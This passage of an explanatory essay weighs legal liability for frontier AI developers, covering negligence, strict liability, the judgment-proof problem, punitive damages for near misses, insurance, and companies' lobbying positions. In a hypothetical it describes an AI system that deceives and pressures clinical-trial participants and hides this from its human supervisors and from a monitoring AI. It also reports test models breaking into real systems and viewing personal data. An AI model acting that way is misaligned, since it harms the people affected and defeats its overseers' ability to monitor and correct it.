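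Nuclear operators and vaccine makers also need the government's permission to run a reactor or sell a vaccine. SB 3444 would have shielded developers without requiring insurance, a fund or permission to release a model. The 150 people in the earlier example could have read the company's safety plan, apart from any redactions, but would have had to prove recklessness to get any money from the company.

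## Would developer liability make a catastrophe less likely?

A developer could believe its models are dangerous and still oppose liability if it thought the threat of lawsuits would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Economic theory gives that view some support, because a large enough catastrophe would cost more than most developers could pay. But the theory gives even less support to making only the misuser liable than to making developers liable.

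### How the threat of damages works

When a business saves money by leaving other people to bear a risk, economists call it a negative externality. A factory that dumps waste in a river, for example, saves the price of a filter but harms the people downstream. Governments can tax some externalities. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains that a tax suits carbon dioxide because scientists can estimate the harm from each ton. A tax on AI risk would be hard to set because nobody can say how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to the risk of a catastrophe. But after an AI system has hurt people, investigators may be able to trace the harm to its developer. A developer that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to prevent it.

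Liability does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that isn't always the developer. If a terrorist needs custom-made DNA to build a pathogen, the company that sells the DNA might be able to stop the attack at less cost than the developer could, by checking its orders.

Suppose, though, that the developer is in the best position to act, and that its model has a 0.1% chance each year of helping someone cause a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $50 million a year in expected harm. The public would be better off if the developer bought it.

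If the law made the developer pay for any catastrophe, and the developer could afford to pay in full, the safeguard would save it $50 million in expected damages, so it would be willing to spend $20 million on the safeguard. But if the developer were worth only $20 billion, a catastrophe would bankrupt it, and it couldn't lose more than it had. Its expected damages would be $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer less than it cost, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. The developer would have to be worth at least $40 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself.

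Liability for damages won't deter a terrorist who is willing to die. If only the misuser is liable, and has no money, the law of damages also gives the developer no reason to buy the safeguard. The developer might still buy it to protect its reputation, or because its managers don't want to help kill people.

### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this gap in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person or company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, and so has too little reason to prevent it. Most misusers are judgment-proof for any serious harm, while a developer is judgment-proof only for harms larger than its assets. Google's parent company, which is worth trillions of dollars, could probably pay for the $100 billion catastrophe, but a startup could not.

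Ramakrishnan warns that the worst misuse of frontier models could bankrupt even the richest developers. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

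He thinks negligence would partly solve this problem. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so each precaution improves its chance of surviving a lawsuit. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a company's lawyers could tell its managers that following the best safety practices might save the company.

Ramakrishnan also gives figures for a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion in damage, and a choice of three safety programs. The last two columns follow from his figures.

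| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program, which would cost it $60 million including expected damages, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. Under negligence, if courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose that one, because it would cost $50 million and protect the developer from all damages.

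But the public would gain most from the comprehensive program, and a court that weighed costs against benefits would require it. The developer could then spend $200 million to comply, or keep the basic program and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Being negligent would save it $140 million on average. On these figures, a negligence rule deters the developer only if reasonable care costs little compared with what the developer has to lose.

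The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts handle causation. A victim normally has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, and the advanced program would prevent only half of the catastrophes that happen under the basic one. If courts could identify that half, a developer with the basic program would pay only for those catastrophes. Its expected damages would drop to $25 million, and it would have no reason to upgrade. Negligence therefore does better than strict liability here only if judges are lenient about causation, as the court in Zuchowicz was.

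### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized the Illinois liability shield, wants strict liability instead. He argues that negligence law requires developers to follow only well-established safety practices, so a developer that already does gains little in court by inventing a better one. Under strict liability, it would gain from any discovery that reduced the harm it had to pay for.

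Weil also argues that a developer can't be found negligent for releasing a model that no known precaution would make safe, because a court couldn't name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees because courts can find a company negligent for selling a product at all. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had no way to prevent its model's dangerous behavior might even invite punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

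The main objection to strict liability, described earlier, is that it makes developers withhold useful answers. A narrower rule would avoid much of this problem. In The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the business law professor Deven Desai suggests applying strict liability when a company loses control of software it was supposed to keep isolated. The public would lose little, because people don't rely on escaped models for things like medical advice. But the rule wouldn't make developers liable if a terrorist misused a model they had deliberately released.

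### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, as the first example showed. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when they can still afford it. If an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages based on that possible catastrophe.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system monitoring it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 in harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of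 that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

The same reasoning could apply to misuse. If a terrorist used a model to make a weak pathogen that injured ten people, a court could ask how likely the terrorist had been to make a deadly one. But if the police stopped the plot before anyone was hurt, there would be no victim to sue the developer, even though the plot had revealed the same weakness in the model's safeguards.

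American law would have to change for this to work. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil admits would be hard to prove in most AI cases. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the awards is a harder problem because state legislatures can't override the Constitution. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that the Constitution would rarely allow them to go far above nine times.

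Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If the jury in Weil's example had put the risk at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have dropped from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate these risks when deciding how strict to be, and must do so before seeing how the system fails. That is a fair reply, but regulators can require a sensible safeguard without the exact figure a jury would need to set damages.

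Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states that the scheme's goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the clinical trial, $2 billion would achieve that only if deploying such a system was certain to produce a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one such deployment in ten did, the court would have to award $20 billion. The rarer the near misses, the larger the awards must be, and eventually the developer can't pay those either.

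Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large disasters only if smaller, more likely incidents tend to come first. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier harm to punish its developer for. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. In the clinical trial example, training the system to be more honest might do both, while banning it from recruiting patients would prevent only the small harm.

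### Compulsory insurance

Weil's other answer to the judgment-proof problem is to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. This would bring in an insurer, which might be more cautious than an optimistic developer. Developers would also pay for risk upfront, through premiums, and not only after a disaster. In an earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also proposed putting part of any punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

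In the first example, insurance that covered the whole $100 billion would give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. The developer would save $50 million in premiums by spending $20 million, so it would have the same incentive as if it could afford to pay for the catastrophe itself. But the insurer would have to know how much the safeguard reduced the risk. If it charged every developer the same premium, the developer would again have no reason to buy the safeguard.

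Developers might also be unable to buy that much coverage. The $20 billion developer would need another $20 billion in insurance before the safeguard paid for itself, while a nuclear plant has to carry only $500 million. Tsalidis argues that some AI disasters would be too large for any insurer to absorb. If so, a strict insurance requirement would in effect ban the models that insurers feared most. Some supporters may want that, but insurers would then be deciding which models the public could use.

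Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different rules for different AI harms and think the availability of insurance should affect how much liability is reasonable.

Weil rejects one possible compromise, which is to cap AI developers' liability as the law caps what nuclear operators pay after an accident. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so the government can cap liability and rely on safety rules to prevent the worst accidents. In his view, nobody can write equivalent rules for very capable AI systems, so a cap would remove one of the few reasons developers have to worry about the worst outcomes.

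### How liability could make developers less careful

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but calls liability "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI, because it could also encourage dangerous behavior.

He is most worried about testing. Suppose a developer could test how much its model would help a beginner make a pathogen. If the test finds that the model helps a lot, and a terrorist later uses it, the victims' lawyers can use the result to show that the developer knew of the danger. The result might also help prove that the model contributed to the attack. If the developer never runs the test, that evidence won't exist. Bad publicity already discourages companies from looking for problems in their own products, and the risk of lawsuits discourages them further.

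Both negligence and strict liability discourage testing, but in different ways. Under negligence, a bad test result can help prove that the company was at fault. But a company can also use its tests to show that it was careful, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, and plaintiffs can use a lack of testing against it. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. Under strict liability, evidence of what the company knew matters less, though it still matters for punitive damages. But evidence that the model caused the harm becomes even more costly to the company, and careful testing is no longer a defense. Ramakrishnan concludes that switching to strict liability wouldn't solve the problem and might make it worse.

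*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing from examples in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. That could be true under negligence, where a company can win by showing that it was careful. Documentation would probably help less under strict liability, unless it helped prevent the harm.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to have stopped developers from testing or publishing so far. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, even though negligence law already applied to the company. But nobody outside the companies knows which tests they decided not to run. Ramakrishnan's concern matters more for AI than for most products, because the public relies on the developers, who employ many of the leading experts, to discover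 the risks. Drug companies and carmakers face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test and disclose.

Liability could also lead a developer worried about lawsuits to release a model's weights. This is the more dangerous form of release, but it could reduce the developer's legal risk because an open-weight model leaves no usage logs for victims to trace. Under negligence, a jury might find that choice careless, which gives the developer a reason to avoid it. Strict liability provides no such reason, according to Ramakrishnan. Developers warn of the opposite effect, that liability would end open-weight release. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how easily victims can trace the model.

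The last danger, which economists call gambling for resurrection, arises after a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion expects to lose a lawsuit for $8 billion. It can rush out a new model that has an even chance of earning $6 billion or causing another $10 billion in harm. If the model succeeds, the company has $11 billion, pays the $8 billion and has $3 billion left. If the model fails, the company goes bankrupt, as it would have anyway. Its owners therefore have nothing to lose by releasing the model, even though it could do the public another $10 billion in harm.

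The temptation is stronger under strict liability because the company is more likely to lose the original lawsuit. Under negligence, it might still win, and acting recklessly again would hurt its chances if the jury found out. But Ramakrishnan thinks any liability large enough to threaten bankruptcy would have some of this effect.

Legislators could reduce these problems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to look for a harm or disclose it, or that didn't hire independent investigators. Directors might also have to pay personally after a catastrophe if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable competitor used. He doubts any of this would be enough without regulation.

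### Evidence from other industries

No study can show whether liability prevents AI catastrophes, because too few have happened. Research on other industries shows that lawsuits can improve safety in ordinary cases. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers investigating car accidents had directly helped start safety recalls. He also cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it loses in court, which would give even a judgment-proof company some reason to be careful. But a catastrophe might happen only once, without the many similar accidents that let lawyers find a car defect and the manufacturer fix it before most of the cars crash.

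Computer security is a closer comparison, but experts disagree about its lessons for AI. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law had pushed companies toward stronger security testing and controls, and could do the same for AI. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Ramakrishnan cites, argue from the history of cybersecurity that liability and insurance have limits as ways to make AI safe.

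A drop in accidents wouldn't show that liability had made models safer, because developers might instead have withdrawn services that did more good than harm, as probably happened with some vaccines.

### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Lawsuits seem to have contributed, but the company was already losing money on its basic business.

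The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court papers, the company listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The article also cites figures that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Even without the lawsuits, it would have needed new investors or much lower costs. The lawsuits may have scared investors away, but these figures can't show whether they did.

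The case is better evidence of the judgment-proof problem. The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney had made an opening bid of $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes Disney's offer as payment for a non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property. If a court ordered such a company to pay injured users $100 million, the users would probably receive only a small part of it. A company close to failing also has less reason to spend money on preventing future lawsuits.

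Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so a developer's value before a disaster may be a poor guide to what it could pay afterward. A developer's bankruptcy also gives victims a reason to sue richer companies that helped build the chatbot, as Garcia sued Google. If courts allow those claims, richer companies have a reason to check how careful their partners are.

### Can liability replace regulation?

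A regulator could solve the problem in the first example by ordering the developer to buy the $20 million safeguard. It wouldn't matter whether the developer was worth $20 billion or $2 million, or whether anyone could later prove causation. But the regulator would have to know that the safeguard existed and worked.

Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. He argues that AI companies understand their models better than any agency does, so agencies would make some rules too strict and others too weak. Rules also require precautions that already exist, while strict liability would reward companies for finding new ones. His approach still leaves room for regulation. He acknowledges that compulsory insurance is partly a form of it, and he sees a case for some direct rules on open-weight models and on protecting models from foreign governments' hackers.

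Some opponents of state AI regulation don't want to rely on liability either. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules but also thought it was too early to rely on existing tort law, because the norms of AI were still developing. If Congress acted on both positions, developers would face little legal pressure from state regulation or liability until those norms had settled.

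Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about regulation. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*, he wrote that detailed government rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were now emerging. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

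The worked examples support his newer view for the largest catastrophes, especially those that might come without a near miss. Damages can't exceed what a developer and its insurers can pay, and punishing near misses works only if near misses occur. For smaller disasters that a developer could pay for, liability gives it a reason to act on risks that regulators have missed. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence liability even under strong regulation, because the industry might gain too much influence over its regulators, or they might lack the expertise they need.

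## Is rejecting liability consistent with believing that one's models could cause a catastrophe?

Several leaders of frontier AI companies have warned that AI could kill a great many people, and some of the same companies have opposed being held liable if it does. These positions are logically consistent, though critics say otherwise, because a company can believe both that its models are dangerous and that lawsuits are a bad way to deal with the danger. But a company that believes this should support a better approach, and several of these companies have supported only weak measures.

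### The charge

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, made an early version of the charge of inconsistency in August 2024. They wrote to Governor Newsom and California's legislative leaders to object to OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which the company had just announced. They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for AI regulation and wrote, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

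OpenAI replied that Saunders and Kokotajlo had mischaracterized its position. It wanted federal rules, and Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. They didn't expect Congress to act, and by December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed such a law.

Their complaint was about regulation generally, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied it to liability in September 2026. He asked CNBC's viewers to imagine that a lab's employee had warned of "a 10% chance of an extinction-level event" while the labs also said, "Take the liability off of our hands." As Pringle explains, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had recently put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. But OpenAI, not Anthropic, had backed a liability shield, so Bessent had combined a warning from one company's employee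 with another company's lobbying.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, made a related demand, although he is much less worried about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him telling the companies, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." So people can want developers to be liable without expecting a catastrophe.

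Senator Josh Hawley argued more simply that anyone who makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. At his September 30 hearing, where Kokotajlo was a witness, he said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to Roll Call. His argument doesn't depend on what a company believes about catastrophes, but those beliefs could help prove recklessness in court, because an executive who has publicly warned of a danger would struggle to deny knowing about it.

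The critics tend to conflate separate complaints. One is that the companies contradict themselves. Another is that the companies are treating other people unfairly, which they could do even if their views were consistent. Some critics also suggest that executives who oppose liability can't really believe their own warnings.

### Four ways to hold both views

An AI developer can believe that its models could cause a catastrophe and still oppose liability for their misuse, because the belief is a prediction and the opposition is a view about what the law should do. Similarly, someone who knows that cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year can oppose making carmakers pay for every crash. But the developer needs a reason for thinking that liability is the wrong response. There are at least four such reasons, and each affects what else the developer should support.

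A developer that rejects liability because it thinks the misuser is the true cause of the harm should want misusers caught. It should check who its users are, keep logs, and tell the police about credible threats. It should also accept liability when there is no misuser. OpenAI has done some of this, for example by requiring identity checks for high-risk cybersecurity work. But it closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account months before the shooting without telling the police, and SB 3444, the Illinois bill it backed, would have shielded developers from liability even when a model acted on its own. Releasing a model's weights is also hard to reconcile with this view, because the developer gives up the logs that could help investigators find the misuser.

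**Rules that prevent harm are better than damages after it.** Dario Amodei gave the fullest version of this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

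Damages can't bring back people who die in a pandemic, which is a good reason to add rules but not to remove liability. American manufacturers of cars, airplanes and most drugs have to satisfy a regulator, and people can generally still sue them. Amodei's essay doesn't mention liability.

A company that relies on this argument should support binding rules even when they are inconvenient. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for outside testing of frontier models. Only Amodei wanted a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the start. Hassabis proposed a government-supervised, industry-funded body whose reviews would at first be voluntary. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

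The companies' detailed proposals have been weaker than the speeches. OpenAI's plan for a federal law would require the government to test models but not let it block them. Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent, a harder standard to meet than the one in Amodei's essay.

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which consisted mostly of rules that applied before any harm. Anthropic also opposed it at first, and wanted to replace much of the pre-harm enforcement with liability. Amodei seems to take the reverse position in 2026, and he has explained why he now wants rules. He wrote that in 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He gave Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy as an example of what could go wrong, saying that requirements that turn out to matter very little could easily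 take up 95% of the effort of complying. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to write rules for, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. He hasn't explained why liability no longer has the role that Anthropic first proposed for it.

**Liability would restrain one company and not its rivals.** If a careful developer slows down for fear of lawsuits and a careless one overtakes it, the public may end up less safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a version of this argument. In this reading, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will carry out the rest of its plan to slow AI development only if the whole industry does the same.

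When asked about executives who call for regulation, Bessent answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In the same interview, he said that the United States must not lose its lead to China. The same worry about rivals would give an American company a reason not to slow down alone.

But liability law usually applies to a company's rivals too. SB 1047, for example, would have covered developers based outside California. The argument works only for rivals that a court can't reach or that have no money to lose, such as a foreign developer that gives its model away. A company worried about other American developers should want the same liability rule for all of them, and a federal bill would be the natural way to get it. The AI LEAD Act would create a national right to sue, but no large frontier developer has endorsed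 it.

A developer might reject liability because it worries that courts would punish the wrong conduct. Lawyers might use its safety tests against it, for example, or a jury might blame it for a crime that no sensible safeguard would have stopped. A developer with this worry should propose liability that targets the right conduct, as Anthropic did in July 2024 when it asked the legislature to judge developers by the quality of their safety plans. It could also ask for expert judges or for legal protection for honest test results. SB 3444 would have done little to correct bad verdicts, because even a developer with a poor safety plan could have qualified for protection.

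### Is it fair to the people at risk?

A company with a coherent reason for opposing liability might still be treating people badly. The patient who died in the earlier hospital example had never used the coding model and earned nothing from it. If only the attacker has to pay, and nobody can find the attacker, the patient's family receives nothing while the developer keeps what it earned from the model.

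A company that doesn't know its product is dangerous may simply have made a mistake. It is harder to excuse a company that predicts the danger, sells the product anyway and then lobbies to leave third parties with the losses.

Anthropic's partial answer is that its work makes a catastrophe less likely. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presented its stock market listing to investors as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. On this view, other companies would build frontier models anyway, so the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders.

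Even if a company lowers the overall risk of a catastrophe, that doesn't settle who should pay for the damage if one happens. Suppose the risk is 5% without the company and 4% with it, and that its own models account for one of those four percentage points. The public is better off on average, but if the company's model causes a catastrophe because someone carelessly switched off a filter, the victims have still been harmed. An ambulance service also saves lives, and it has to pay if its driver carelessly runs someone over.

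A better defense is that someone else should compensate the victims. If everyone benefits from AI, taxpayers or the whole industry could contribute to a fund, as reactor operators do for nuclear accidents. A company that proposed such a fund while opposing lawsuits would offer victims something in return, but SB 3444 included no fund.

Bessent's example, an extinction-level event, is the one in which liability matters least. Nobody would be left to sue or be compensated, no court would exist to hear a case, and the threat of damages adds nothing to the incentive executives already have to avoid their own deaths. The charge of unfairness is much stronger for a disaster that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people. Courts would still be open, many victims would have survived with medical bills, and the developer might be able to pay damages. SB 3444 would have protected developers in those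 cases.

### Does opposing liability show what executives believe?

Executives who believe their models could cause a catastrophe have a financial incentive to oppose liability, because their companies might have to pay for the damage. Some critics instead take this opposition as evidence that executives are exaggerating the danger, perhaps to make their products sound powerful. They reason that executives who truly expected a catastrophe would welcome laws that made their companies more careful.

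Suppose a bill would make a developer pay for any catastrophe its models caused, and the developer could pay up to $20 billion. If its executives put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, they expect the bill to cost $20 million a year (0.1% of $20 billion), which a frontier developer might hardly notice. If they put the chance at 10%, they expect it to cost $2 billion a year, so executives who believe in the danger would have a hundred times the financial incentive to oppose the bill.

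Public estimates of the danger need adjusting before they go into this formula. Hubinger's 10% was an upper limit, covered a decade and included AI from every developer. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 1% a year. If five developers were equally risky, each would have about a 0.2% chance a year of causing the disaster. If courts still functioned afterward, which they wouldn't after extinction, a developer that could pay $20 billion would face expected damages of about $40 million a year.

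Executives who dismiss the risk of catastrophe would also have reasons to oppose liability. Many bills also cover more common harms, so a company may worry about suits over suicides or false statements. Even a suit the company wins costs money, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal emails and test results, which may embarrass the company or help its competitors.

Those everyday reasons don't explain support for SB 3444 very well, because the bill would have shielded developers from liability only after a catastrophe. A company that was certain no catastrophe would happen would have gained nothing from that shield. OpenAI's support therefore suggests, if anything, that someone there thought a lawsuit over a catastrophe was possible. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national one, which may be another reason it supported the bill.

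If companies that believe their models could cause a catastrophe oppose liability about as often as companies that don't, a company's opposition is only weak evidence of what its executives believe. Suppose that the executives of 100 companies believe their models could cause a catastrophe and the executives of another 100 don't, and that 70% of the believers and 80% of the disbelievers oppose liability. Of the 150 opponents, 70 would be believers, so the chance that a randomly chosen opponent is a believer would be about 47%, compared with 50% for a company whose position is unknown.

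These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If 80% of believers and 70% of disbelievers opposed liability, perhaps because believers had more money at stake, the chance that an opponent was a believer would rise to about 53%. Opposition would be strong evidence of disbelief only if believers seldom opposed liability. If 20% of believers opposed it, compared with 80% of disbelievers, that chance would fall to 20%.

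Support for liability is slightly stronger evidence of a developer's beliefs than opposition is, because support is rarer. On the original figures, 30 believers and 20 disbelievers would support liability, so a supporter has a 60% chance of being a believer. Anthropic's 2024 request that developers share liability is therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is of insincerity, but neither is strong evidence alone.

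Conduct that costs a company money should be better evidence of what it believes. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. Companies with nothing to fear from AI would seem unlikely to do that. But *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) says the real reason could be financial, because Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money so fast. For Anthropic, at least, the figures don't fit that explanation well. Mowshowitz calculates from its filing that it had $131 billion on hand and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so it might still have welcomed a slowdown.

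### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public faces penalties for misleading investors, unlike a person discussing extinction in an interview. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company must file before first selling stock to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged this concern existed even "within our organization".

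Anthropic also told investors that people could use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", that attackers had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail to stop them. If someone later used Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers could read these passages to the jury as proof that Anthropic had foreseen such an attack.

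They could also use what Anthropic disclosed about its own tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models broke into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One found a password, gained an administrator's access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, but the organizations could sue for negligence whether or not they were.

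Anthropic also treated liability as a business risk. It warned that a severe incident could expose it to legal claims, and that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover the harm. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes the company's warning that AI agents could cause harm while acting for users, leaving courts to decide who was responsible. Anthropic evidently doesn't expect to be protected by the rule that only the misuser pays.

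How much do these statements show about what Anthropic believes? Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if its filing contains an important falsehood or leaves out something that made it misleading. The company can't escape by showing that it took care. Investors therefore get roughly the strict liability that victims of a catastrophe don't have. (It applies only once the registration takes effect, which it had not done by late October.)

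However, the penalty mostly discourages companies from leaving out risks. Investors rarely sue because a company warned them too much, so its lawyers have good reason to list dangers they consider remote. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, according to Ortutay, while its rival SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words by Mills's account, but the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400, even though quantum computers are not generally expected to end humanity. The word "could" can also refer to a chance of one in ten thousand or one in four.

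The State of AI, a news site, had predicted that Anthropic would present the danger to humanity as a danger to the business, because securities law is written as if the worst outcome for an investor is losing money. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic explicitly named the danger to humanity, but it described much of the rest in terms of lost customers, damage to its reputation and new regulation. Mowshowitz thinks it played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning extinction only briefly to sound like a normal company.

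The filing is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's management considers a catastrophe possible, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is. Amodei's own estimate is a more useful guide to that, though he faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

### A company is not one person

A company's warnings and its lobbying often come from different people, but Bessent's charge assumes that the same people hold both views. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Those people are mostly researchers. Lobbyists and lawyers usually write the letters to legislators, and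 trade groups write many of them on behalf of dozens of companies. The researchers who fear extinction may never have discussed liability bills with the lobbyists who oppose them.

Chief executives such as Altman and Amodei have less of an excuse, because they speak about the danger themselves and can change what their companies lobby for. If either thinks liability would make a catastrophe less likely but lets his company fight liability to save money, the charge of hypocrisy is fair.

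American corporate law gives directors wide discretion over how to run a company, including which bills to fight. It doesn't require executives to oppose an expensive law, though they might say they owe this to shareholders. Many shareholders also own parts of hospitals, banks and other businesses that a large cyberattack would damage, so a law that made AI developers more careful might be in their interest.

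The excuse is weakest for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people the company's conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. After the share sale, a company owned by the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust would choose a majority of the board. Outside investors would therefore have little power to force Anthropic to oppose a liability bill. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so it has similar freedom.

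Competition may put more pressure on executives than the law does. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and Mills notes that the company admitted the models' abilities could advance faster than its safety measures. A company in that position may oppose a costly law that its leaders would accept if they were sure every competitor had to obey it.

### Five companies compared

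| Company | On catastrophic risk | On liability |
|---|---|---|
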